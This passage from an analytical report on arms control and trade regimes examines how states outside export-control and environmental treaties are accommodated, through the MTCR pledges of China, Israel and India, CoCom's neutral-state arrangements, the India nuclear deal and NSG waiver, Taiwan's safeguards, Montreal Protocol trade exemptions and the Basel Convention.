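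Exports continued after the 2002 rules. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, names Pakistan, North Korea and Iran among the recipients of Chinese technology. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, citing official US reports, states that the Chinese government has stopped transferring complete missile systems, but that other Chinese entities were still supplying controlled items to programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan in 2018. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a May 2026 report by the same service that makes the same distinction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes a US finding that China had not kept its November 2000 promise.

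All of these judgements come from one side, the United States. American law requires an annual report to Congress on how other states keep their arms control commitments, and the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) includes the MTCR in its scope. The reports sometimes give little evidence. The finding on China, for example, mentions sanctions in 2021 against three Chinese entities but gives no details of what they had sold. If a bilateral understanding has no procedure for sharing evidence, an outsider can freely deny such a finding, and other governments have little basis for judging the finding themselves.

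### Israel's pledge and India's path to membership

In 1991 American officials concluded that Israeli companies had supplied missile components to South Africa. President George H. W. Bush waived sanctions, and at about the same time Israel agreed to apply the MTCR guidelines. Spector notes that this pledge to the United States exempts Israel from sanctions under American missile law. The United States had offered China much the same deal, relief from penalties in return for limiting its exports.

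Israel gave up less by making the pledge than it might seem, because the guidelines restrict exports but let a country keep its own missiles, which Israel is widely understood to have as part of a nuclear deterrent. Israel also depends heavily on American military technology, so losing its exemption would harm it. The table of contents of the U.S. State Department (2023) compliance report lists only China under the MTCR heading. The lack of a public finding against Israel is weak evidence of good conduct, because Washington has political reasons to avoid criticising an ally, but it does mean Israel has kept its exemption.

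India was at first a target of missile controls. In 1992 the United States sanctioned its space agency and a Russian supplier over a sale of rocket engines. In July 2005 India promised to align its export lists with the MTCR's as part of the nuclear agreement it was negotiating with Washington. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), records that members welcomed India's plan to adhere that September and that President Obama backed its membership in November 2010. Italy blocked India's application in October 2015. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, attribute this to an unrelated dispute over India's arrest of two Italian servicemen. India joined in June 2016 after what NTI calls a "deal" with Italy.

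India did not have to give up any missiles to join. The United States had earlier made some applicants eliminate their Category I systems, and South Africa also had to end its satellite launch programmes. Spector compares India's treatment to that of France, Russia, Britain and the United States, which also kept their missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that membership may have appealed to India partly because it made the country's existing long-range missiles look more legitimate. Membership also had a practical benefit for India, which had kept the BrahMos, a cruise missile developed with Russia, just under the 300-kilometre limit. Soon after India joined, the two countries agreed to extend the missile's range.

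China and India both had nuclear missiles and control lists close to the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but only India was admitted. A 2005 Arms Control Association article describes India's non-proliferation record as strong and China's as mixed. The United States also actively supported India and opposed China. Because India had both the stronger record and American support, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

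### Formal adherence since 2014

In 2014 the members created an official status for non-member states that apply the rules. A state writes to the French foreign ministry, which acts as the regime's point of contact, and makes a political commitment to control everything on the annex according to the guidelines. The members do not vote on this commitment. WorldECR's *Ringing the changes* quotes the members' wording, under which it also covers "any subsequent changes to the Annex or Guidelines".

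Unilateral adherence suits states that a single member keeps out of the regime. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists four adherents, Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. According to Brockmann and colleagues, Türkiye has blocked Cyprus's application for many years, several members have opposed Kazakhstan's, and Russia has refused applicants from the EU and NATO since 2004, which probably explains why Estonia and Latvia are not members. Adherence can also lead to membership, as South Korea's case shows. *Missile Technology* (2001), a chapter of a US Commerce Department report, lists South Korea as a unilateral adherent, and the country joined the regime that year.

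Estonia and Latvia were the first to use the new procedure. In April 2017, a statement on the regime's website, posted by Murphy (2017), still listed only those two. Brockmann and colleagues date Kazakhstan's adherence to 2018–19, but NTI's date of October 2017 must be closer, because Spector already counted Kazakhstan in April 2018. The MTCR's anniversary message of October 2022 lists only these three countries, so Cyprus came later.

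Four adherents in more than a decade is a poor result. China, Israel, Iraq, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia had declared that they would follow the guidelines, but as of 2022 none had filed the formal notice. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that states see adherent status as second-class membership and fear that it may become permanent. Adherents can attend briefings on changes to the annex, propose their own changes and sometimes receive presentations on enforcement. But members have provided these benefits irregularly, and many officials outside the regime do not know about them.

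Formal adherence may not bring relief from American sanctions either. The statute requires an understanding to which the United States is a party, and a letter to the French foreign ministry may not count as one. A state seeking relief would be safer getting Washington's agreement in writing.

### Adopting a fixed list or every later change

A fixed commitment applies the rules as they stood on a given date. The outsider knows exactly what it has accepted, and its parliament can approve a finished text. But the text goes out of date, as China's acceptance of the 1987 guidelines showed, and the outsider can keep its promise while selling things that members have since agreed to control.

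An adherent that makes an updating commitment, like the one in the 2014 procedure, promises to follow the members' list as it changes. Most changes are small. According to NTI, the only change in the April 2024 annex was to a technical note on iron alloys. But members occasionally change the purpose of the rules, as they did in 1992 and 1993, and the adherent is then committed to a policy it had no vote on. Its courts may also object to foreign governments changing its criminal law.

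Members can also loosen rules. In 2020 the United States began to treat some large drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, although the annex places them in Category I. According to Alberque and Wright, it acted alone after failing to get the other members' agreement. An adherent that had promised to follow the guidelines was still bound by the stricter text. If it had promised to follow them "as the United States applies them", its duty would have changed when American sales policy did. A bilateral understanding is therefore safer if it refers to the text the members have agreed.

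As a compromise, updates to the list could take effect automatically after a notice period of, say, six months, unless the outsider objects. If it objects, the two governments consult, and the benefits tied to that item stop until they agree. The outsider keeps control of its law, and the recognising government doesn't have to reward compliance with an old list.

The gaps in China's promises suggest several other points to settle in the text.

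| Point that caused trouble | Wording that would address it |
|---|---|
| A missile's advertised range | Define range and payload by what the system can do, as in 1994 |
| Components and factories | Name the whole annex, including production equipment and technology |
| Contracts already signed | Give a date after which all deliveries need a licence, whenever the parties signed the contract |
| Sales by companies | Require the government to license, investigate and prosecute, as well as to refrain from selling |
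| Disputed evidence | Set a deadline for answering an inquiry and say what information each side must share |

Clearer terms can't make an unwilling government comply, but they make it harder to excuse a breach as a difference of interpretation. They are also harder to negotiate. China might have refused the 1992 bargain if it had named the whole annex, leaving the Americans to choose between a partial promise and none.

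### Neutral states and the Western embargo

The United States had used similar bargains for a much wider range of goods during the Cold War. From about 1950 until 1994 most NATO countries, together with Japan and later Australia, coordinated their controls on strategic exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Neutral states left a gap in these controls, because Sweden, Switzerland and Austria bought advanced Western equipment and also traded with the East. They could not openly join one bloc's embargo without compromising their neutrality.

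In 1951 Swiss and American officials reached an informal understanding, later called the Hotz–Linder agreement after its negotiators, under which Switzerland limited its strategic exports to the East. Switzerland stayed outside CoCom and kept its access to Western supplies.

Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act of 1979, as Congress amended it in the 1980s, turned this practice into a general rule. If negotiations with a country outside CoCom led to export restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, American officials had to treat exports to that country like exports to a CoCom member. By the early 1990s Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland received this treatment.

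In a typical arrangement, the buyer's government certified that the goods would not leave the country without its permission, and could later confirm that they had arrived. American exporters then needed fewer individual licences for sales to that country. The phrase "comparable in practice" referred to results, so a neutral government did not have to adopt CoCom's rules by name or say it supported the embargo. It could present the controls to its public as a way of keeping access to foreign technology.

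These states gained easier access to computers and electronics that their industries bought all the time. China's reward for its promises was mostly an end to penalties, which stops being an incentive once the penalties are gone unless there is a real prospect of their return. A Swedish importer would have noticed the loss of favourable licensing almost at once. Sweden had also seen a company punished for a breach. Datasaab had supplied the Soviet Union with air traffic control equipment containing American parts, and in 1984 its successor paid a fine of about $3 million in the United States. Sweden tightened its controls on re-exports of foreign high technology two years later, though it was also under other American pressure.

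CoCom members could also be unreliable. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, both from member countries, had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Section 5(k) reasonably took into account how a country's controls worked as well as its membership. When the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, all the states with section 5(k) treatment except Hong Kong were among its founders.

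### Whether the deals changed conduct

China's promises of 1992, 1994 and 2000 all came with relief from American sanctions. That relief was a large part of what Washington had to offer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deals from that of the sanctions. The sanctions probably led China to negotiate, but they did much less to stop the trade, since Washington punished some of the same companies repeatedly.

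The best evidence that the wording mattered is the difference between missiles and parts. China's early promises concerned complete missiles, and according to American reports, the government stopped transferring them. The trade in parts, which the 1994 ban left out, continued. But the wording does not seem to have been decisive, because American reports indicate that the trade in parts went on for at least two decades after China promised in 2000 not to help in any way.

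One explanation is that a government can stop a large missile sale much more easily than it can police thousands of companies selling valves and electronics. According to Spector, American officials have generally taken this view, saying that China is committed to controls but cannot enforce them across so much trade. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's article describes China's compliance as "bargain-embedded", meaning narrow, legalistic and largely tactical. After the sanctions of December 2004, for example, NORINCO offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions, but Washington refused. Both accounts may be right for different ministries and at different times.

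China's self-interest also explains part of the record. Spector quotes two former American officials, Robert Einhorn and Gary Samore, who attributed the 2002 control list both to talks with the United States and to China's growing awareness that such weapons threatened its own security. Demand for complete missiles may also have fallen, because a country that has received a missile factory has less need to import them. If so, China lost little by ending those sales, and their end is weaker evidence that the deals worked than it appears.

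The American offer also lost value. Congress tightened controls on satellite exports in 1999, and after the 2001 sanctions Chinese rockets no longer launched American satellites. With the main commercial benefit gone, China had little to gain from further restraint, and Washington had less it could threaten to withdraw.

India's interests are easier to see, because it changed its export lists while seeking nuclear trade and recognition as a responsible power. Israel and the neutral states wanted to protect their supply of American technology. In these cases the deal gave a government a way to act on an interest it already had, and gave others a text they could hold it to. Spector similarly finds that outside events, such as a change of leadership or the collapse of the Soviet Union, contributed to nearly all of the MTCR's successes, but that the agreed standard helped diplomats make use of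 those events.

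## Trading with a state outside a treaty: nuclear supply to India and Taiwan

India wanted to buy uranium and reactors from countries that had agreed not to sell to it. Between 2005 and 2008 the United States arranged an exception, under which India opened some of its reactors to international inspectors and kept its nuclear weapons. Taiwan also buys nuclear goods, but it is outside the treaty system because other governments excluded it, whereas India chose not to join.

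### The rule that closed the market

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a device before 1967. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts *safeguards* (inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all its nuclear material. India has not joined. It first tested in 1974, so it could join only by disarming, an unusually large concession that it refuses to make.

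Article III.2 of the treaty, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lets parties supply a state outside the treaty as long as the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of exporting governments that formed after India's 1974 test (CAPSS, 2026), adopted a stricter rule in 1992. Its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states and to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India could not accept such safeguards and keep making weapons. But the members could waive their guideline by consensus, without amending the treaty.

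### What India promised

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the bargain on 18 July 2005. In the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2005), Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to work with allies to adjust international rules. Singh made more promises, including the missile export commitments described earlier. India's separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006), lists several of Singh's promises as already fulfilled.

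| India's promise | Position in March 2006 |
|---|---|
| Separate civil from military facilities and declare the civil ones | New |
| Put civil facilities under safeguards | New, except for four reactors already covered |
| Accept an Additional Protocol (wider reporting and access) for civil facilities | New |
| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | Already its practice |
| Work towards a treaty ending production of nuclear material for weapons | Already its stated position |
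| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | Already its practice |
| Match its export controls to those of the NSG | Done in the previous year |

Four of the seven promises therefore required India to change little. They still had some value, because India now had trade to lose if it broke them. India also passed its main export control law in May 2005, two months before the joint statement, and may have done so with the deal in mind.

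India did not promise to join the NPT, stop producing plutonium for weapons, limit its arsenal or accept a legally binding ban on tests. According to a 2005 report by the Arms Control Association, Singh told the Indian parliament that nothing in the statement limited the weapons programme. The American official Nicholas Burns denied that Washington was recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state.

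### Fourteen reactors in, eight out

Under the separation plan, India offered to place 14 of its 22 conventional (thermal) power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did two breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. India also promised to shut down CIRUS, the research reactor that had supplied plutonium for its 1974 test.

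According to the plan, the share of thermal capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65%. This overstates the concession, because six of the 14 reactors needed no new deal. Four were already under safeguards, and two large Russian ones then under construction at Kudankulam were going to be, as a condition of their sale. The Congressional Research Service therefore counted eight reactors as newly opened to inspection. The 22 reactors had a combined rated capacity of about 6,780 megawatts. The six made up about 2,620 megawatts, or 39%, and the eight added 1,760, or 26%. Excluding the effect of finishing Kudankulam, the plan raised coverage from 39% to 65%.

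India chose which reactors to offer. It could exclude a reactor that did no military work simply because the reactor stood inside a larger strategic site. India also kept the sole right to decide which future reactors were civilian.

India completed the list of 14 reactors in 2014. By October 2026 it had 24 operating power reactors, according to Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026), so the original count no longer reflects its fleet. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, refers exporters to the IAEA's updated annex for the current list of covered facilities.

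### An agreement that covers listed facilities

A typical NPT party has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country. India's agreement, in force since May 2009, covers only particular items. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) applies safeguards to facilities that India adds "on the basis of its sole determination", to imports whose suppliers require safeguards, and to nuclear material produced with either. India may not use any of these for military purposes. Rediff reported that the first two reactors came under the agreement in October 2009.

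India had promised safeguards "in perpetuity", but it tied that promise to foreign fuel supplies. The preamble to its safeguards agreement describes access to the international fuel market as an "essential basis" of India's consent and says India may take "corrective measures" if foreign supplies fail. It does not define these measures. They might mean drawing on a fuel reserve or buying elsewhere, which would be harmless, but critics feared they might mean taking reactors out of safeguards. In that case, a supplier that cut off India's fuel over misconduct could also cause inspections of those reactors to end.

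India's civil and military nuclear programs are also less separate than a list of reactors suggests. Some plants are under safeguards only while they handle safeguarded material. With the agency's agreement, India can also remove material from safeguards by substituting an equivalent amount. In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, Robertson and Carlson describe three groups of facilities: civilian and safeguarded, civilian and unsafeguarded, and military. They warn that even some safeguarded operations may add to India's stock of unsafeguarded weapons-usable material, and want India to renounce the provisions that permit this.

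Robertson and Carlson expected the larger Kalpakkam breeder, which is excluded from safeguards, to start in April 2016 and open a new route to unsafeguarded plutonium. It did not sustain a chain reaction until April 2026, according to Rediff.

### The suppliers' exemption

The NSG adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September 2008, working from an American draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, complained that the United States had put heavy pressure on six governments that had opposed the exemption. The text, in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets members sell nuclear goods to India for use in safeguarded civil facilities, despite the rule on comprehensive safeguards. Members must tell one another about the most sensitive transfers they approve.

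The exemption rests on India's commitments, which its foreign minister restated during the meeting (*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, 2008). It contains no snapback, so restrictions would not return automatically. The members consult under paragraph 16 of their guidelines if one of them thinks that circumstances require it. Paragraph 16 names a nuclear explosion as grounds for consultation, although the waiver does not directly mention tests, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) stressed. Members may respond by ending supply, but only if they agree to do so. American law is stricter, since the US exemption for India lapses if the president determines that India has tested.

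The exemption also left transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology under the group's ordinary rules. In 2011 the members changed those rules to require recipients to be NPT parties. The change took away part of what India thought it had gained, and India had no vote on it.

### Whether the exception rewarded staying out

Non-nuclear-weapon states had given up the option of a bomb and accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities, partly to get civil nuclear trade. India now had that trade on easier terms. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to grant India a waiver a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF went further and argued that the waiver violated the NPT. That claim is hard to reconcile with Article III.2, which requires safeguards only on what is supplied. But in 1995 the treaty's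 parties had declared that new supply should depend on comprehensive safeguards, so the charge that the waiver broke a political commitment is stronger than the charge that it broke the treaty.

Invented numbers can illustrate the worry about incentives. Suppose a state values nuclear trade at 100, and puts the burden of joining the treaty at 70 and the burden of a special deal at 20. Joining would leave it 30 better off, and the special deal 80. If r is its chance of getting the deal, holding out is worth 80r on average, which is more than joining is worth if r is above 0.375. Holding out is more attractive than this suggests, because the state could still join later if no deal came. An exception granted to one holdout is harmful to the extent that it raises r for the others.

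A Pakistani magazine article had described the 2005 statement as giving India virtual nuclear-weapon status (Farooq, in *Joining the Club*). Pakistan, the obvious next candidate, asked Washington for a similar deal and did not get one. It turned to China, which had been supplying reactors for Pakistan's Chashma site since the 1990s. When China joined the NSG in 2004, other members understood that it would finish its existing contracts and sell Pakistan nothing further. In 2010 China confirmed that it would build two more reactors at Chashma, saying that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. It never asked the NSG for an exemption. Two larger Chinese reactors near Karachi followed, and work began on another at Chashma in 2024. The IAEA safeguards these plants but still has no access to Pakistan's military facilities.

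This only partly supports the critics. China's sales began long before the India deal, and its official justification did not depend on that deal. But governments that had just waived the rule for India were in a weak position to insist on it for Pakistan, and their objections did not stop the sales. The wider rush that critics feared has not happened. No state has left the NPT to seek India's terms, but very few states were outside the treaty to begin with, so this is no assurance that an agreement with dozens of outsiders would avoid such a rush.

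Naming India in the exemption probably helped to keep r low for everyone else. The alternative, a set of criteria that any outsider could try to meet, would have been fairer and would have given Pakistan and Israel a reason to improve their safeguards. But every holdout would then also have known what it had to do to trade without joining the treaty.

### The case for partial safeguards

Defenders of the deal replied that some safeguards were better than none. Three decades of refusing to trade had not disarmed India, and nobody expected another decade to do so. The deal opened eight more reactors to inspectors, along with every reactor India imported later. India also aligned its export controls with those of the suppliers.

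The main counterargument is that the deal might have helped India's weapons programme even if inspectors could account for all the imported uranium. India was short of uranium in the mid-2000s, and its own mines had to supply both power stations and weapons. Importing uranium for the safeguarded reactors left more domestic uranium for other uses, including weapons. It is difficult to say how much this helped the weapons programme, because India does not publish its military production and could have put weapons ahead of electricity without the deal.

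The two sides were partly measuring different things. Safeguarding 14 reactors is clearly better than safeguarding six if the aim is to keep foreign goods out of bombs. But the percentage of reactors covered is a poor measure of how well safeguards limit the arsenal, because India needs only a few unsafeguarded facilities to make its weapons material. A government that recognises part of an outsider's programme should work out in advance whether the part left out is enough to cause the harm it wants to prevent.

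### Uranium came quickly, reactors did not

According to *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?* (Kumar, 2026), France, Russia and Kazakhstan signed nuclear agreements with India before the United States did. Governments that had resisted the exemption later also signed agreements with India. India gained access to uranium from Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia, and reactors that had been short of fuel could run closer to full power.

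Foreign companies also announced at least six reactor projects. The French firm Areva planned six reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, with a capacity of more than 9,000 megawatts. By late 2026 no French or American reactor had started operating under the deal. American companies had sold no reactors, although the United States had done most of the diplomatic work. Only Russia, which was already building reactors at Kudankulam, went on to build more.

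Local protests delayed work at several sites, and the 2011 Fukushima accident and high construction costs added to the difficulties. The largest obstacle specific to India was a liability law that its parliament passed in 2010, when the Bhopal chemical disaster was still strongly remembered. In most countries, only the plant's operator pays for a nuclear accident. As Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains, the Indian law let the operator recover its payments from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for this. Foreign firms were reluctant to take on this open-ended risk.

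India's SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on 20 December 2025, repealed that law and opened nuclear power to private companies. An operator can now recover compensation from a supplier only if the contract allows it or someone intended to cause the damage. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* objects that the act bars civil courts from hearing claims it assigns to other bodies.

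The government published draft rules on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 4 September. According to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026), the draft would allow a foreign design to be licensed only if the regulator in its country of origin had approved it and a reactor of that design was already operating somewhere, which would exclude some of the newest small reactors. In late October, King, Stubb & Kasiva's *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026) still described projects as dependent on the act's commencement provisions and implementing rules. It is too early to tell whether the new law will bring in the sales that the old one discouraged.

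India has also sought to join the NSG since 2016, and Pakistan applied within days of India. The group has 48 members and admits new ones by consensus. China wants India to sign the NPT first, and CAPSS also reports opposition from some European states. The bid was still open in June 2026, when India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported that Slovakia had reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership. India already has access to most of the trade, but membership would give it a say in changes like the one in 2011 and a veto over Pakistan's admission.

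### Taiwan and its American guarantor

Taiwan's government, the Republic of China, ratified the NPT in 1970. The following year the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations, and the IAEA then ended Taiwan's membership. Taiwan says it still observes the treaty, but it cannot sign an ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which does not treat it as a state.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) continues to carry out inspections in Taiwan under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States. According to IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), known as INFCIRC/158, the agency keeps an inventory of nuclear items that the United States has supplied and of material that Taiwan produces with them. Taiwan may not use anything on the inventory for a military purpose. The United States has its own right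 to inspect these items under its cooperation agreement with Taiwan, but suspends that right while the agency inspects them. If the agency's board finds that the agency cannot verify an item, the item automatically comes off the inventory and the United States may inspect it again. The agency may also give the United States the information it needs to do so.

Taiwan has accepted more than the 1971 text requires. According to its Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan agreed in 1998 to the measures in the IAEA's model Additional Protocol, earlier than most of the agency's members did. It agreed through an exchange of letters, which avoided the question of whether Taiwan could sign as a state.

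The United States has been able to enforce these safeguards in a way the agency could not. In the 1970s and 1980s Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon, much of it around a research reactor that had been under the safeguards in IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969) from the start. Inspections did not end that work. In 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for reactor fuel and for its defence.

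The same dependence exposes Taiwan to changes in American policy. Washington broke off diplomatic relations in 1979, and the nuclear arrangement survived because Congress kept existing agreements in force through the Taiwan Relations Act, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*. A later Congress could repeal that provision. If the United States ended nuclear cooperation, Taiwan would lose its main supplier and the agreement that underpins its safeguards, and few other governments would risk Beijing's anger to replace either. Other countries also have to trust that Washington would act against a partner it wants to protect. It did so in 1988, but the evidence came from American intelligence, and Washington could have withheld it.

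India bargained to avoid depending on a single supplier. Its separation plan called for a strategic fuel reserve and for fuel from companies in several countries. The United States also agreed that if supplies failed, it would help India convene other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain. No single government can now cut off India's fuel as Washington could cut off Taiwan's, so India's supply is safer, but it is also harder for other states to enforce India's promises.

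## Tying trade to compliance

India and Taiwan each trade on terms they agreed with particular suppliers. Some treaties instead set out in advance how all members must treat outsiders, so a government considering staying out can see what it would lose. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes two such clauses that are common in environmental treaties. Under one, members should encourage outsiders to join. The other restricts trade with outsiders unless they meet the treaty's requirements. Who decides whether they meet them is different in each of the agreements on ozone, hazardous waste, wildlife and shipping.

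### The ozone ban and its exemption

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required parties to stop importing the main CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) from states outside the protocol in 1990, and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Similar bans cover chemicals that the parties added later. A state that ratifies the protocol but not a later amendment still counts as an outsider for the chemicals that amendment controls.

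Paragraph 8 allows trade with an outsider if it is "determined, by a meeting of the Parties, to be in full compliance" and has submitted supporting data on its production, imports and exports of each chemical. A committee of ten governments reviews the data before the full meeting decides. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that in its early years the committee concentrated on missing data and never tried to check whether reported figures were true. An outsider could therefore qualify on unverified figures.

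An outsider that fails the test remains under the ban. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the parties extended the ban to certain products containing CFCs or halons, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. They also considered banning goods made with these chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea in 1993 because the cost of detecting traces would have far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. Proposals to bar uncertified AI from trade would face the same difficulty with goods designed using an uncertified model.

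Article 4 also requires parties to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals, and not to subsidise such exports. Neither rule applies to equipment that recycles or destroys the chemicals, or to technology for developing substitutes, so an outsider could still buy what it needed to comply.

### How often the parties used the exemption

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists nine decisions from 1992 to 2012, some of which only interpret the rules. The parties exempted at least 15 states by name, one of them, Poland, twice, and offered temporary relief to several wider groups.

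| Year of decision | States that received relief | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Colombia | From January 1993 until it became a party |
| 1992 | Any outsider that reported compliance by 31 March 1993 | Until the 1993 meeting |
| 1993 | Jordan, Malta, Poland, Turkey | Until the 1994 meeting |
| 2003 | States that certified compliance and planned to ratify the latest amendment | Until the 2005 meeting |
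| 2005 | Belgium, Poland, Portugal, Tajikistan | Until the 2006 meeting |
| 2012 | Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya, Nicaragua | Until the 2013 meeting |
| 2012 | Other developing countries that met similar conditions by 31 March 2013 | Until the 2013 meeting |

Colombia is the only state in the table that the parties exempted by name while it was still outside the protocol entirely. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* describes it as "not yet Party", and the exemption was to end once it joined. The wider offer of 1992, in *Decision IV/17C*, lifted only the ban on exports, so parties could sell to the states it covered but not buy from them. According to Victor, the committee examined data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13 as sufficient. At their next meeting, the parties extended the relief only for the four states that had asked for more time to ratify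 an amendment (*Decision V/3*).

The later cases also involved existing parties that were slow to ratify an amendment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/3* expresses regret that Belgium, Poland and Portugal would miss the deadline "despite their best efforts", and *Decision XVII/4* treats Tajikistan the same way. In 2012 the parties even exempted six states whose cases the committee had not specifically considered, because its general report showed them in compliance. *Decision XXIV/2* requires any state wanting a longer exemption to reapply each year.

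Paragraph 8 requires compliance but doesn't require an outsider to promise to join. In practice, the parties used it mainly to give states time to finish ratifying. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/3* made the intention to ratify an explicit condition of the 2003 offer. There is therefore little evidence about a state that complies fully but intends never to join. Such a state could ask for an exemption, but it would have to persuade the other governments every year.

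Kazakhstan had no exemption. By 2010 it was the only party outside the developing-country group that had not ratified the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/17* notes that this prevented it from trading with parties in ozone-depleting substances, particularly HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. The parties urged it to ratify so that trade could resume. Under the 2003 decision, developing countries would not have counted as outsiders for HCFCs until 2016, when their own limits were due to begin. When the parties brought those limits forward to 2013, they also moved the trade date, through the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/9*.

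### Trade, money or cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the WTO. Victor thinks the trade threat "helps explain" why so many countries joined. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting members and limiting ozone depletion. South Korea, a common example, exported cars, refrigerators and electronics. It joined in early 1992, before parties had to ban imports of listed products from non-members.

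Parties also had little to lose by carrying out the threat, as Barrett has argued. Refusing CFCs from outsiders protected their own producers from competition and discouraged factories from moving abroad to escape the rules. A threat of exclusion is credible when the harm that parties avoid by carrying it out is greater than their own loss, and they easily met this condition.

But countries had other reasons to join. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs. The OECD gives its initial size as $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover India and China when they joined. The parties then agreed on $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so the trade ban alone probably put less pressure on them than on South Korea.

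Victor's account also shows how members used money as leverage. The committee told Lithuania that international institutions would not pay for its ozone projects unless it ratified the London Amendment of 1990. Mauritania, already a party, had repeatedly failed to report its baseline data. When the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to funding, Mauritania supplied the data within days.

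Substitutes lowered the cost of giving up CFCs for everyone. The chemical company DuPont announced in October 1986 that alternatives to the main CFCs could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Industry had predicted high costs, but American case studies cited by the OECD found that many firms eliminated CFCs faster or more cheaply than expected. A country deciding whether to join in the 1990s therefore faced lower costs than one deciding in 1987.

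The OECD did not try to estimate how much each cause contributed, because the parties had aimed several measures at the same goals. Judging by its membership figures, the trade ban was probably not decisive alone. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment, even though a state that had not ratified an amendment counted as a non-party for the chemicals it added. Some of the states that had not ratified may have traded little in those chemicals or had slow parliaments. The most plausible reading is that the trade ban mattered most to exporters and the fund to poorer countries, while substitutes made it easier for both to agree.

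### The United States and the trade in hazardous waste

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international shipments of hazardous waste. Under Article 4, a party may not export such waste to a non-party or import it from one. Article 11 makes an exception for separate agreements with non-parties, provided their terms are "not less environmentally sound" than the convention's. The governments that make the agreement judge for themselves whether it meets this standard. They must notify the secretariat, as the Basel Convention's *Bilateral, Multilateral and Regional Agreements and Arrangements* explains, but they don't need approval from the other parties.

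The United States is the most important country outside the Basel Convention. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it signed the convention in 1990 and the Senate consented to ratification in 1992, but the president cannot ratify until Congress passes implementing legislation. In *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*, Yang and Fulton (2016) argue that the legal question of whether existing American law gives the government enough authority to implement the convention has been a bigger obstacle than Washington politics, which many people blame for the delay.

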